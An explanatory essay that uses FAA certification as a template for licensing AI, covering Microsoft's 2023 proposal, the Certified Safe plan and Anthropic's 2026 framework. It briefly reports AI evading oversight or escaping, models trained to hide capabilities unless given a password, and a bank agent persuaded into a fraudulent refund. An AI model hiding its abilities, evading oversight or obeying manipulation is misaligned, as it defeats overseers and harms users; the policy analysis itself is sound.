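# Aviation's type, production, operator and pilot certificates as a template for licensing AI

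## Aviation's separate certificates and the parties in the AI supply chain

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, issues separate certificates for an airliner's design, the factory that builds it, the finished aircraft, the airline that operates it and each pilot who flies it. Anyone designing a license for advanced AI must likewise decide what needs approval and who must comply. In 2023, Microsoft proposed licensing both highly capable models and the data centers that run them. Several 2026 proposals are modeled on the FAA, but what "an FAA for AI" would mean depends heavily on which of the certificates it copies.

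The National Research Council's *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998) traces the US certification system to the Air Commerce Act of 1926, before which the federal government had no formal role in the safety of civil aircraft. The first regulations took effect on December 31, 1926, and in March 1927 officials certificated their first aircraft, an open-cockpit biplane. Congress rewrote the law in 1938 and 1958, and in 1994 it moved the 1958 act into Title 49 of the United States Code, which now sets out the FAA's powers.

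Section 44702 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code lets the FAA issue nine kinds of certificate. Five of them matter for an ordinary airline flight: type, production, airworthiness, air carrier operating and airman certificates. The other four are for design organizations, airports, navigation facilities and "air agencies" such as repair stations. Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations contains the working rules, which the government keeps current online in the eCFR. Part 21 covers designs, factories and individual aircraft, Part 61 covers pilots, Part 119 covers the certification of airlines, and Part 121 covers how airlines must operate.

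### What each certificate approves

A **type certificate** approves a design. Under section 44704 of the U.S. Code, the FAA must issue one when it finds that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the minimum standards. Engines and propellers have their own type certificates. Part 21 of the eCFR, *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, sets out the procedure and allows any interested person to apply.

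The applicant and the FAA first need a certification basis, the list of requirements the design must meet. By default, these are the airworthiness rules in force on the day of the application. If the design has a novel feature that those rules do not adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The applicant then submits drawings, specifications, test reports and calculations, and conducts the flight tests. An airliner must fly at least 150 hours to show that it is reliable, or 300 if it has turbine engines of a type that no certificated aircraft has used before. The FAA can accept a departure from a rule if another feature of the design provides equivalent safety. It must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category, so an applicant who has met every written rule can still fail.

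The type certificate includes the design itself, the operating limitations, a data sheet and the regulations against which the FAA recorded compliance, so the approval covers the aircraft as flown within those limits. The certificate normally has no expiry date, and the holder may sell it or license it to another manufacturer. It mainly lets the holder seek the next two approvals and does not, on its own, allow anyone to carry a passenger.

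A **production certificate** approves a manufacturer's system for building duplicates of an approved design. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, an applicant must hold the type certificate, have licensed rights to it, or hold the approval for a modification of the design. FAA staff then audit the organization, the plant and the quality system. Part 21 requires the quality system to include control over design data, so that workers use only current, approved drawings; control over suppliers; inspections, with a flight test of each aircraft in most cases; internal audits; and a procedure for "quality escapes", meaning faulty products that have already left the system. The company must also name an accountable manager with authority over all production under the certificate.

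Unlike a type certificate, a production certificate cannot be transferred. The rule includes no explanation, but a likely one is that a quality system depends on the people who run it, while a set of drawings stays the same whoever owns it.

In return, a manufacturer with a production certificate can get its aircraft approved faster. It can obtain an airworthiness certificate for each new aircraft "without further showing", although the FAA may still inspect the aircraft. A manufacturer can also build under the type certificate alone, normally for no more than six months, but it must then present every aircraft for inspection, and the FAA warns that its limited resources may cause delays. The production certificate therefore lets the FAA rely on the manufacturer's process instead of examining every aircraft. To back this arrangement, Congress set a fine of up to $1 million per aircraft for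 a certificate holder that knowingly presents a nonconforming aircraft for its first airworthiness certificate.

An **airworthiness certificate** belongs to one aircraft. The registered owner applies for it, and the FAA issues it after finding that the aircraft conforms to its type certificate and is in condition for safe operation. An aircraft can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. A jet that matches its drawings in every part may still be unfit to fly because its wing is badly corroded. An unapproved modification can make a well-kept jet fail on conformity even if it flies well. The certificate passes to the new owner when the aircraft is sold. An airliner's certificate stays in force only while the aircraft remains on the US register and its maintenance and alterations follow the rules.

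An **operator certificate**, called an air carrier certificate in US law, approves an organization. Section 44705 of the U.S. Code requires the FAA to issue one if it finds, after investigation, that the applicant has adequate equipment and can operate safely. The certificate must specify the places the airline may serve and the airways it may use. Under Part 119, which implements the statute, a company authorized to operate as a direct air carrier receives the certificate (eCFR, *Certifications, authorizations, and prohibitions*), and a scheduled carrier must also obtain a set of detailed operating terms (eCFR, *Contents of operations specifications*).

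Airplanes of the same model must meet the same design rules, but they can fly under quite different operating rules depending on how they are used. The National Research Council pointed out that an airplane with a type certificate in the "transport category" may or may not be flown by an airline. A company might instead use the same model as a business jet.

A **pilot certificate** approves one person. Under section 44703, the FAA issues an airman certificate to an individual whom it finds qualified for the position and physically able to do the job. The certificate must name the capacity in which the holder may serve, and a pilot in scheduled air transportation needs the grade of "airline transport pilot". Part 61 bars anyone from serving as a required pilot without a certificate or a special authorization. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also requires pilots to meet recency and medical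 requirements before they use the certificate. The FAA's *Continued Operational Safety* lists mechanics, repairmen and dispatchers as airmen too.

Under the statute, an airman certificate goes to an "individual", which in US statutes ordinarily means a human being. An air carrier certificate goes to a "person", a term that ordinarily includes companies.

### One scheduled flight

A flight from Chicago to Denver on a leased twin-engine jet involves certificates held by several parties. The manufacturer holds the type certificate for the model, and its engine supplier holds another for the engines. The manufacturer also holds the production certificate for the plant that assembled this jet, although a licensee could have built it instead. The leasing company is the registered owner, so it applies for the airworthiness certificate, which transfers with the jet if the company sells it. The airline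 holds the operator certificate, and Chicago and Denver are among the places it may serve. The captain and first officer each hold an airline transport pilot certificate.

The law divides responsibility for a leased jet between the airline and the manufacturer, and neither can shift its share to the other by contract. According to the National Research Council, the airline keeps full responsibility for the jet's airworthiness, even though it doesn't own the jet and may send it to an outside shop for repairs, while the manufacturer is responsible for the condition in which the jet was first delivered.

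### Why the certificates are separate

Suppose something is wrong with the Chicago flight. If the designers underestimated the load on a bracket, every jet of that model has a weak bracket, even if the factory followed the design exactly. If a worker at the plant drilled holes out of line for a week, the design is fine and only that week's jets are suspect. Corrosion from years of winter operation might affect this jet and no other. An airline that schedules crews without enough training puts passengers at risk even in a sound jet, and a captain whose eyesight has failed is a danger in any aircraft he or she flies.

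Each of these faults shows up under a different kind of examination. Calculations and flight tests can expose the fault in the bracket, and an audit of the plant has a fair chance of catching the drilling fault. Finding the corrosion requires inspecting the individual jet. The airline's failing calls for an inquiry into its management and training, and the captain's calls for a medical examination. A regulator that merged these examinations into one approval would have to repeat the design review whenever a pilot changed jobs, or skip some of the checks.

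The certificates also identify each party's duties. The Supreme Court relied on this division of duties in a 1984 decision about the FAA's liability for negligent certification, which the National Research Council summarizes. The court held that the manufacturer and operator have the duty to ensure that an aircraft conforms to safety rules, and that the FAA's job is to police their compliance. On that view, a certificate identifies the responsible party and gives the FAA power over that party, but it is not a government guarantee.

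The FAA keeps power over certificate holders because it can take their certificates away. Under section 44709 of the U.S. Code, it may reinspect an aircraft or a production certificate holder at any time. It may also reexamine a pilot, but must first explain in detail its reasonable basis for doing so. If safety and the public interest require it, the FAA can then amend, suspend or revoke "any part of a certificate". It must tell the holder its reasons and, except in an emergency, give the holder a chance to answer. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal body, and the appeal normally puts the order on hold.

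In an emergency the order takes effect immediately. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the Board to review whether the emergency is real. The Board must decide that question within five days and the appeal itself within 60 days.

The FAA can act against one certificate at a time, so it can target a single party. It can stop a captain from flying while the airline puts another pilot on the route. It can suspend an airline while the jet flies for a different carrier. If it suspends the manufacturer's production certificate, the plant loses its fast route to approval for new jets, but Part 21 does not make a delivered jet's airworthiness depend on the plant keeping its certificate.

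The certificates are not fully separate. The production certificate presupposes an approved design, and the FAA checks each aircraft against that design, so a serious defect in the type design undermines the approvals that depend on it. A problem with a pilot does not undermine the design approval in the same way. At least one rule also deliberately links pilot certificates to design approval. The FAA must revoke an airline transport pilot certificate if its holder knowingly makes false statements about certain safety-critical systems on behalf of a company seeking or holding a type certificate for a large airplane.

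The FAA does not do all the checking itself. Congress allows it to delegate examination, testing, inspection and the issuing of certificates to qualified private persons. The FAA can withdraw a delegation whenever it sees fit and reverse the delegate's decisions. Since 2020, apart from routine tasks, it may not delegate findings on critical features of large airplanes until it has reviewed the underlying assumptions about human factors, including how pilots will react. Separate certificates therefore do not guarantee that different people do the examining for each one.

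### The parties behind an AI system

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. The developer is the organization that trains the model, adjusting the weights until the model produces useful output. Anyone who has the weights, the software to run them and suitable hardware can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It is typically not limited to one task, so the same weights may be used to help a student with an essay and to sort insurance claims.

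Someone other than its developer often decides what a model is used for. For example, a bank may want an AI agent to handle customer service in its app. An agent is a model connected to software tools that let it carry out tasks as well as write replies. The bank's agent can look up balances, explain fees, block lost cards and pay refunds of up to $200. It must ask a bank employee to approve larger ones. The same employee reads conversations that the system has flagged and can take over from the agent at any point.

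The bank pays for access to a model that a developer trained. The developer rents machines from a cloud company, the compute provider, whose data center stores the weights and runs the model each time a customer writes in. The bank is the deployer because it wrote the agent's standing instructions, chose its tools, set the $200 limit and decided to offer the agent to customers. The customer who types a request is the user and sets the agent's task. The employee, who works for the deployer and has the authority to stop the agent, is a supervisor rather than a user.

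The arrangement has common variations. If the bank finds the model too chatty, it may want it fine-tuned on ten thousand old customer-service transcripts. Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's behavior, usually by changing some of its weights or adding new ones, so the fine-tuned model is no longer quite the one the developer tested. Or the bank may choose an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. It could then run the agent on its own machines, or on machines it rents directly, and the developer might never know that the bank is using its model.

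One company can play several of these roles. A developer that offers its own chatbot to the public is also the deployer. Google trains models, runs data centers and sells finished AI products, so it could fill every company role in the bank example except the bank's. Roles overlap somewhat in aviation too, since the manufacturer of the Chicago jet holds two of the certificates, but aviation law already specifies which duties belong to each role.

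Now suppose the user is a fraudster and the bank's agent pays them a $5,000 refund. The developer's training may have left the model too easily persuaded to ignore its instructions, in which case other deployers' agents probably share the weakness. The data center may have been running an outdated version of the model. The bank may have connected the refund tool without enforcing the $200 limit, so the limit existed only in the agent's instructions. Or the request may have reached the employee, who had forty others waiting and clicked "approve".

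Each explanation points to a different party and would need a different kind of evidence, much as the faults on the Chicago flight did. It is less clear how the aviation categories should apply. The jet is one object with a serial number, but the "individual aircraft" at the bank might be a stored copy of the weights, a running copy on a particular server, or the whole agent with its tools and instructions. There is also no obvious pilot, because the employee watches, the customer makes requests, and the model does most of what a pilot would do with the controls. The table lists the candidates for each certificate.

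| Certificate | What it approves | Holder on the Chicago–Denver flight | Who might hold it for an AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | A design, with its operating limits | The aircraft manufacturer | The developer, for the trained model? The bank, if it fine-tunes the model? |
| Production | A quality system for building duplicates | The aircraft manufacturer | The developer, which releases the weights? The compute provider, whose machines load and run them? |
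| Airworthiness | One aircraft | The leasing company, as registered owner | The developer or the compute provider, for each running copy? The bank, for its finished agent? |
| Operator | An organization and its procedures | The airline | The bank, as deployer? The developer, when it serves the public directly? The compute provider? |
| Pilot | One person | The captain and the first officer, each separately | The employee who supervises? The customer who gives the instructions? The model itself? |

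## Microsoft's 2023 proposal to license models and data centers

In May 2023, Microsoft proposed licenses for two of the parties in the bank example: the developer, if its model was powerful enough, and the compute provider. The bank, its employee and its customers would not have needed a license. Microsoft had an interest in both licenses because it was a major investor in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and had built a supercomputer in Iowa for OpenAI to train its GPT models.

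### Altman's call for a licensing agency

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for licensing nine days earlier, on May 16, at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. He also wanted a set of tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and independent experts to audit the results.

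Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody can build without a license, and Altman agreed that OpenAI's tools should need one too. But he told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of 2023 did not need a licensing scheme. He had in mind later systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, wanted rules for particular uses of AI and opposed a new agency. When Graham pressed her, she conceded that some tools might need a license.

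### Three layers and two licenses

Microsoft published its own plan, *Governing AI*, on May 25. In it, Brad Smith (2023), the company's vice chair and president, endorsed Altman's call and backed a new agency to run the licensing. He argued that the law should follow the structure of the technology, with different duties for applications, the models behind them and the data centers they run on.

Applications would stay under existing law. A bank may not discriminate by race or gender when it grants mortgages, and Smith saw no need for a new law just because the bank uses AI to help it decide. He also argued that a model's effects on people depend heavily on how it is used, so in many cases an organization can test for them only in the finished application. He said existing agencies would need more AI expertise, and that the FAA, for example, would have to evaluate how manufacturers use AI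 in developing new planes.

A "highly capable" model would need a license. Smith wanted this requirement to cover only a small number of frontier models. He thought they needed separate treatment because developers could not fully predict how the models would behave. Even after rigorous testing, Microsoft had sometimes learned the outer limits of a model's abilities only through controlled releases.

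Under the proposed license, a developer would notify the regulator before a large training run. The developer would also assess the model for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities, have internal and external experts test it before release, and pass several checkpoints. The remaining risks would determine how widely the developer could deploy the model. After release, the developer would keep monitoring whether the safeguards worked and whether the model stayed under human control.

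Smith does not make entirely clear what the license would permit. His text refers to a license "to develop or deploy" a model, but his chart shows safety and security requirements before release, followed by a license to deploy the model for permitted uses. A regulator approving development would have no finished model to examine, so it would be judging the developer's plans and precautions.

The regulator would also need a way to tell which models count as highly capable. Smith suggested starting with compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. He called it an imperfect proxy that was unlikely to last, since better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less compute. He wanted to move "in short order" to a threshold based on capabilities that affect safety and security. This would be closer to the danger, but researchers would first have to agree on which capabilities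 to measure and how. It would also be harder to plan around, because a developer can estimate compute before training starts but may not know what the model can do until training is over.

To get a data center license, the facility's operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly comply with export controls, which restrict sending technology abroad. The licensed operator would then have continuing duties, including protecting the models from attack and exchanging information about threats with the developer and the regulator. Smith saw data centers as a good point of control because highly capable models required huge amounts of computing power and specialized chips.

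### How the licenses lock together

Each license would help enforce the other. A developer could deploy a licensed model only in a licensed data center. The data center's operator would check its customers, which would help the regulator confirm that the developers among them had the right licenses. Smith suggested that operators might also report any use of compute that looked like a large training run. A developer trying to avoid the model license would then need to find a great deal of computing power outside licensed data centers.

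The customer checks come from banking's "know your customer" rules, which require a bank to verify its customers' identities, judge the risk they pose and watch their transactions for signs of crime. Smith added two more duties and called the set "KY3C". Developers would have to know their cloud, which meant using licensed data centers. In sensitive uses, whichever company deals directly with a customer, whether developer, application provider or cloud operator, would have to know that customer. The public should be able to know the content, through labels on AI-generated video and audio. Smith left open who would collect and keep the customer data.

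Smith proposed an extra rule for AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or a city's traffic. The government would define which of these systems are high-risk. Developers would have to build in a "safety brake" that detects unintended behavior and disengages the system, and infrastructure operators would have to test the systems regularly. The systems could run only in licensed data centers, whose operators would have to be able to step in if the application's own controls failed. An electric utility could build its own data center and apply for the license. Smith counted customer service agents among the low-risk tools, so this rule would not have covered the bank's refund agent.

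Smith took the idea from elevators, which the public distrusted until Elisha Otis cut the cable of one in front of a crowd in 1854 and its brake held. He also mentioned the collision-avoidance equipment on airliners, which leaves safety-critical decisions to the pilots. He acknowledged the worry that an advanced AI system, unlike an elevator, might work around its brake. He answered that outside testers had found OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude not capable enough to evade human oversight. Those tests covered the models of early 2023, and he accepted that testing would have to continue.

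### Comparison with the aviation certificates

The model license is the part of the proposal most like aviation certification. Like a type certificate, it would approve a design before general use and could limit that use. But it would also let the developer put the model into service, which a type certificate alone does not do. The FAA also starts from written airworthiness rules, while Microsoft could only offer to help governments work out the requirements.

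| Certificate | Closest match in Microsoft's plan | What the plan lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The model license | An established set of requirements from which to draw a certification basis |
| Production | None | Approval of a quality system for copying the approved model |
| Airworthiness | None | Approval of each running copy |
| Operator | None | Approval of the deployer's organization and procedures |
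| Pilot | None | Approval of the person who instructs or supervises the system |

The data center license doesn't correspond to any of the five aviation certificates. Its proposed conditions are mostly about security and emergency control, although a data center is a little like a factory in that it loads and runs copies of a model. Smith compared the license to the regulation of telecommunications networks and critical infrastructure.

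Suppose the bank's agent paid the fraudster $5,000 because the bank never enforced its $200 limit. The AI regulator would have power over the developer and the compute provider, neither of which made the mistake, but the bank would hold no AI license for it to suspend. Banking and consumer regulators would have to deal with the bank under their ordinary powers. Those powers may well be enough for a bank, which already answers to regulators, but are less likely to be enough for a deployer in a business that nobody supervises closely. The plan's closest equivalent to an operator certificate is its rules for critical infrastructure, which require the operator to test its systems and keep them under human control, but even there the license goes to the data center.

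Some critics doubted that a single agency could license AI. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies regulation, said in Communications Daily's *Microsoft President Smith Wants AI Regulator* (2023) that a nuclear commission has nuclear reactors to regulate, whereas AI "isn't a single product or entity" and has uses from cars to medical technology. Microsoft's layered proposal partly meets this objection because it leaves the regulation of those uses to agencies that already know them. The objection applies more strongly to the model license, because a regulator would have to approve a general-purpose model without knowing most of the jobs it will do, whereas the FAA approves an airliner for a narrow job.

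### Other ways to divide the licenses

Microsoft's pair of licenses is one of several possible arrangements. Gregory Smith's article for the legal site Lawfare, *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), describes three. A government could issue one license before development begins, with conditions that last through training and deployment. It could issue separate licenses for separate stages. Or it could require a license only for deployment, but grant it only to developers that had trained their models safely and securely.

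He illustrates the stages with Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft would need a license for its data centers. OpenAI would need a second license to train a model in one of them, and a third to offer the finished model to customers. This divides Microsoft's proposed model license in two, which would settle the ambiguity over developing and deploying. It also has an advantage familiar from aviation, because a regulator could stop a model from serving customers while the developer went on training a corrected version. With a single license, the regulator would have to write that distinction into the conditions.

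A deployment license with conditions on earlier training is probably the closest of the three to a type certificate, since the main decision comes once there is a design to test. Its weakness is that this decision may come too late. Gregory Smith, then a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, warned that a rival country could steal a model still in training from a poorly secured computing cluster. Refusing the developer a license afterward would not get the model back.

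All three options depend on tests that he considered immature. Leading developers were still finding safety problems and new abilities in models they had already released. He therefore wanted licensees to test at regular intervals during training, before deployment and continuously after it. The Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency could run the system, but the federal government lacked expertise in machine learning and would have to build it.

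### The September 2023 testimony

Brad Smith made the case to the same Senate subcommittee on September 12, 2023. Its leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, had already proposed their own framework. According to the technology news site GeekWire, the framework would create an independent oversight body and require companies developing AI for high-risk applications to register and obtain licenses. Smith's written testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), supported the framework and restated Microsoft's proposals for two licenses, the KY3C duties and safety brakes. He was firmer about deployers of infrastructure systems, saying they should have to prove that they could operate the brakes.

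Smith also borrowed the idea of shared safety standards from aviation. Countries set these standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization, so an airplane can fly from Brussels to New York "without being re-fitted over the Atlantic". He hoped that an AI system one country had evaluated as safe could qualify as safe in another.

Smith's spoken comparisons were looser. He told the senators that people need a license before they drive, and that a company should have to meet a similar requirement before making "the model or the application available" (Quartz, 2023), although the blueprint had left applications to existing law. City A.M.'s *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI firms to ensure safety* reported that he told a conference in Britain that a powerful model would probably need to pass a safety review "just like an aeroplane, a bus, and an automobile". Smith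 used a license that approves a person and a review that approves a machine to argue for the same AI license, and neither comparison explains why the data center should need one.

### Would licensing protect incumbents?

Critics immediately suspected that licensing would benefit the companies asking for it. Kahn (2023), in the Fortune news report *Microsoft*, described the fear of "regulatory capture", in which large companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. GeekWire noted that Microsoft had nearly 350 employees working on AI governance and that few other companies could match its resources for handling a licensing program. Supporters of licensing also worried about this. Lucy Powell, then the British Labour Party's digital spokeswoman, wanted to avoid creating "tech monopolies", and Gregory Smith warned that overly complex rules could entrench a few powerful companies.

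Kahn explained that open-source developers were unlikely to be able to carry out customer checks, because anyone can download their models and use them for almost anything. He also saw a possible way around the data center license, because a startup called Together had proposed training large models on networks of unused computers, including people's laptops.

Microsoft's reply is spread across several sources. In the blueprint, Smith wrote that he did not want to regulate the wider "ecosystem" of models. The data center license would be open to companies other than the giant cloud providers, and developers could choose among several vendors or build their own facilities. He told Politico, in *It's time to regulate AI like cars and drugs*, that getting a license should not be too complicated, slow or expensive, and that he expected the rules to apply to Microsoft and OpenAI. Altman denied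 that OpenAI wanted regulatory capture.

These answers are decent for a small company whose modest model would need no license, and for a new cloud company that can afford good security. Microsoft's point that the rules would also bind it is weak, since the complaint is that Microsoft can bear the cost more easily than its rivals. Its answers also do little for a developer who wants to release the weights of a highly capable model. The scheme would allow such a model to run only in licensed data centers, but people who downloaded the weights could run them elsewhere. In his September testimony, Smith acknowledged that the effect on open-source models needed deeper thought, but he did not propose an exception.

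### Microsoft's position since 2023

Axios' *Microsoft shifts AI focus off Sam Altman* (2024) reported that in February 2024 Smith announced a "big change" toward supporting open-source developers. Altman's emphasis had also shifted when he returned to the Senate in May 2025, where Fortune (2025) reported that he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow down American AI.

Meanwhile, in February 2025, Microsoft adopted rules for its own models, which it revised a year later as its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company runs benchmarks on its most advanced models during and after training to look for early signs of dangerous abilities. A model that shows such signs gets a deeper assessment, with outside testers where Microsoft thinks them appropriate. If the model could give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, for example, Microsoft must reduce the risk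 to "medium" or "low" before release. If Microsoft cannot do so, it promises to pause development and deployment.

The framework includes much of what the 2023 license would have required, such as risk assessment, testing before release and monitoring afterward. It also classifies risks by capability, as Smith had wanted, although compute still helps to determine which fine-tuned models Microsoft assesses. But it is a company policy, not a licensing proposal. Microsoft's executive officers, or their delegates, make the final decision to deploy, so the company that would have applied for a license approves its own models. However, the policy does cover any model within the scope of the frontier-model rules in the European Union, California and New York.

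Smith commented on government approval again in July 2026, in an interview with Nolan (2026), *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*. The previous month, the Commerce Department had used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models over a cybersecurity risk. An executive order that month had also set up a voluntary review of new models before release, while explicitly avoiding formal licensing. Smith agreed that frontier models need assessment before release and said the government had been right to act on the information it had. He objected that export control was the only regulatory tool available, and wanted transparent rules and better tools, applied without a heavy hand.

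Smith neither renewed nor withdrew his call for licenses in that interview, and the 2026 framework does not withdraw it either. Later in July, Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which opens by describing how the open-source pioneers of the 1980s challenged the belief that software would advance only under tight company control. The 2023 plan relied on tight control of the most capable models, which it would have kept in data centers licensed by a regulator.

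## The type certificate: approving a model before release

Microsoft's model license would have required developers of powerful models to seek government approval, but the company did not work out how a regulator should reach its decision. *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for approving frontier models in the United States, adapts the FAA's detailed procedure for approving aircraft almost step by step. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive also called for regulation modeled on the FAA, but his company's detailed proposal would let developers release models without prior approval.

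### How the FAA approves a design

Suppose the manufacturer of the Chicago jet has designed a successor. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate, and for a project of this size the FAA sets up a board to oversee the work. According to *Certified Safe*, the manufacturer and the FAA then define the requirements and plan how to show compliance before anyone tests the aircraft.

Many of the requirements in the certification basis are easy to measure. A twin-engine airliner that loses an engine during takeoff must still be able to climb at least 1.2 feet for every 100 feet it moves forward once it has reached 400 feet. Its emergency lights must provide the required brightness for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The Airbus A380 also had to meet 32 special conditions, including one for the stairways between its decks.

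The manufacturer next writes a certification plan, which sets out the tests, procedures and schedule for producing evidence on every requirement. The FAA should be able to tell from the plan that successful results will show compliance with the whole certification basis. The FAA publishes guidance on how to show compliance with many common requirements, such as those for emergency lights, so the manufacturer doesn't have to invent its own tests for them.

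The manufacturer then runs the tests and submits the results, explaining how they relate to the requirement where that isn't obvious. The FAA decides whether the evidence is good enough, a decision known as a finding of compliance. It repeats a sample of the tests, and its own pilots fly the aircraft. After the last finding, it issues the type certificate with a data sheet that records operating limits, such as the maximum weight and speed. The manufacturer must also provide instructions for continued airworthiness, which tell owners how to inspect and maintain the jet.

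The FAA delegates some of these findings to private engineers called designees, who may work for the manufacturer or as outside consultants. It can also authorize a unit inside the manufacturer to make findings. An engineer may therefore decide, for the FAA, whether her own employer's wing meets a requirement. She probably knows the wing better than any official, but she has a conflict of interest.

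The FAA also depends on the manufacturer to tell the truth. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion after US prosecutors charged it with a fraud conspiracy over the 737 MAX.

### The same steps for an AI model

*Certified Safe* proposes that a hypothetical Federal AI Administration approve models. Developers would have to report to it any plan to train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). No model had been trained with that many when the proposal came out.

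The developer would need its first approval, a training authorization, before training began. In its application, it would describe the model, the training data, the schedule, and the safety and security measures. It would also predict how well the model would perform at a series of checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through training. A board of officials and independent experts would then examine the predictions.

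This step goes further than the FAA's oversight of a prototype aircraft. The proposal includes it because someone might steal or misuse a powerful model long before its official release.

During training, the developer would test each checkpoint and compare the results with its predictions. If the model turned out much more capable than expected, the developer would have to strengthen its security, and the board could pause training. Meanwhile, the regulator and the developer would write the certification basis and the certification plan. Training a frontier model takes months, so writing these documents during training would reduce the delay before release.

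The requirements would depend partly on where the developer planned to use the model. A model for trusted employees might face fewer tests for bias than a public chatbot. As in aviation, the regulator could set special conditions for new features. If testers discovered that a model could browse the internet by itself, for example, the regulator might require it to obey the files that list which parts of a website automated visitors should avoid.

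After training, the developer would run the planned experiments, including standard tests and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. Some requirements would be too abstract for a single test, so the developer would have to break them into smaller claims and provide evidence for each. The regulator would have full access to the model and could repeat a sample of the experiments without telling the developer which ones it had chosen.

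If the model failed a requirement, the developer could change the model, but would then have to repeat many of the tests. The developer could instead narrow the planned use so that the requirement no longer applied, much as a manufacturer can accept a lower weight limit for a jet.

A developer whose model is approved would receive a model deployment card and instructions for continued safety. The card would state the conditions for legal deployment, and the instructions would require periodic tests and incident reports. The regulator would also carry out inspections. The card closely resembles an aircraft's data sheet but, like Microsoft's model license, would also let the developer put the model into service.

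### Five unsolved problems

The plan sorts its difficulties by how hard they are to solve. Five get the worst grade, "deep", which means approval will not work without significant further research.

A developer could evade certification by getting a certificate for one model and serving customers another, or by secretly using an uncertified model inside the company. It could also hide a model's capabilities during testing. Researchers have shown that a developer can train a model to act less capable unless the user enters a password. *Certified Safe* compares this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. A Volkswagen employee told regulators about the devices, so the paper recommends legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

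Another problem is writing a certification basis whose requirements are specific enough to test but together cover every serious danger. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that drug regulators have an easier job because they have long experience of how drugs cause harm and know, for example, to check for liver damage. For some harms from AI, nobody can yet list the possible outcomes or estimate their probabilities. A long and precise list of requirements could therefore make a model look safer than it is. *Certified Safe* suggests starting with broader principles, but these are harder to test.

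Even with a good list, the regulator would need reliable tests. A model that refuses a thousand requests for help with a weapon may still agree to the next one if the user words it differently. Aircraft tests can miss problems too, but engineers understand far better how a wing that passed one test will behave under a slightly different load.

The compute threshold will also become less useful over time, as Brad Smith expected of Microsoft's threshold. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters, or learned numbers, outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. If a regulator kept the threshold fixed, it would miss dangerous models, but if it lowered the threshold, it might receive more applications than it could handle.

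The last problem is delay. The author worries that slow approvals could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI, and presents much of the plan's timetable, including the overlap between training and planning, as a way to save time.

The aviation comparison is weakest on requirements and testing. The FAA can rely on its findings because it has a trusted list of requirements and accepted ways to test them. Without these, an AI regulator could copy every document in the process and still not know whether a certified model was safe.

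### Anthropic's "FAA for AI"

Until 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mostly supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety practices. He thought stricter rules would probably miss the real dangers because nobody knew what form those dangers would take. He changed his position after concluding from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, that AI posed a serious risk to cybersecurity.

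In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and proposed regulating them through an agency like the FAA. Developers would have to submit their models to a qualified third party for testing. If a model did not meet high safety standards, its release "should be blocked or reversed". Amodei wanted to limit this power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He added that later systems might need stricter rules, more like those for nuclear materials.

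The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published with the essay, would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in *Certified Safe*, but the financial conditions would exempt small companies. Anthropic expects that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

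A covered developer would have to test its models for the four risks and publish the results when it released a significantly more capable model. It would publish a broader risk report at least every six months and tell the government about serious safety incidents within 15 days. It would also have to hire an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted report, examine the developer's most capable models and publish a review.

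The framework does not require a developer to get the government's permission, or to wait for the evaluator to finish a review, before releasing a new model. The public could therefore be using a model before any outsider had published a judgment on it.

Anthropic offers lawmakers several options for stopping dangerous models. An agency could check for four violations: missing reports or evaluations, an unqualified or biased evaluator, an evaluator who had too little time or access, and a finding by the developer or evaluator that the deployed models pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then fine the developer or stop it from deploying more covered models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use. Lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for these remedies and could bar it from acting on its own assessment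 of the risk.

These powers resemble the FAA's authority to suspend a certificate more than its authority to issue one. A manufacturer must persuade the FAA that its design complies, and gets no certificate if the evidence is inconclusive. Under the framework, an agency facing inconclusive evidence would have to let the model stay on the market unless the developer had broken one of the rules. The ban on further models could block a release, as Amodei demands in his essay, but only after a violation.

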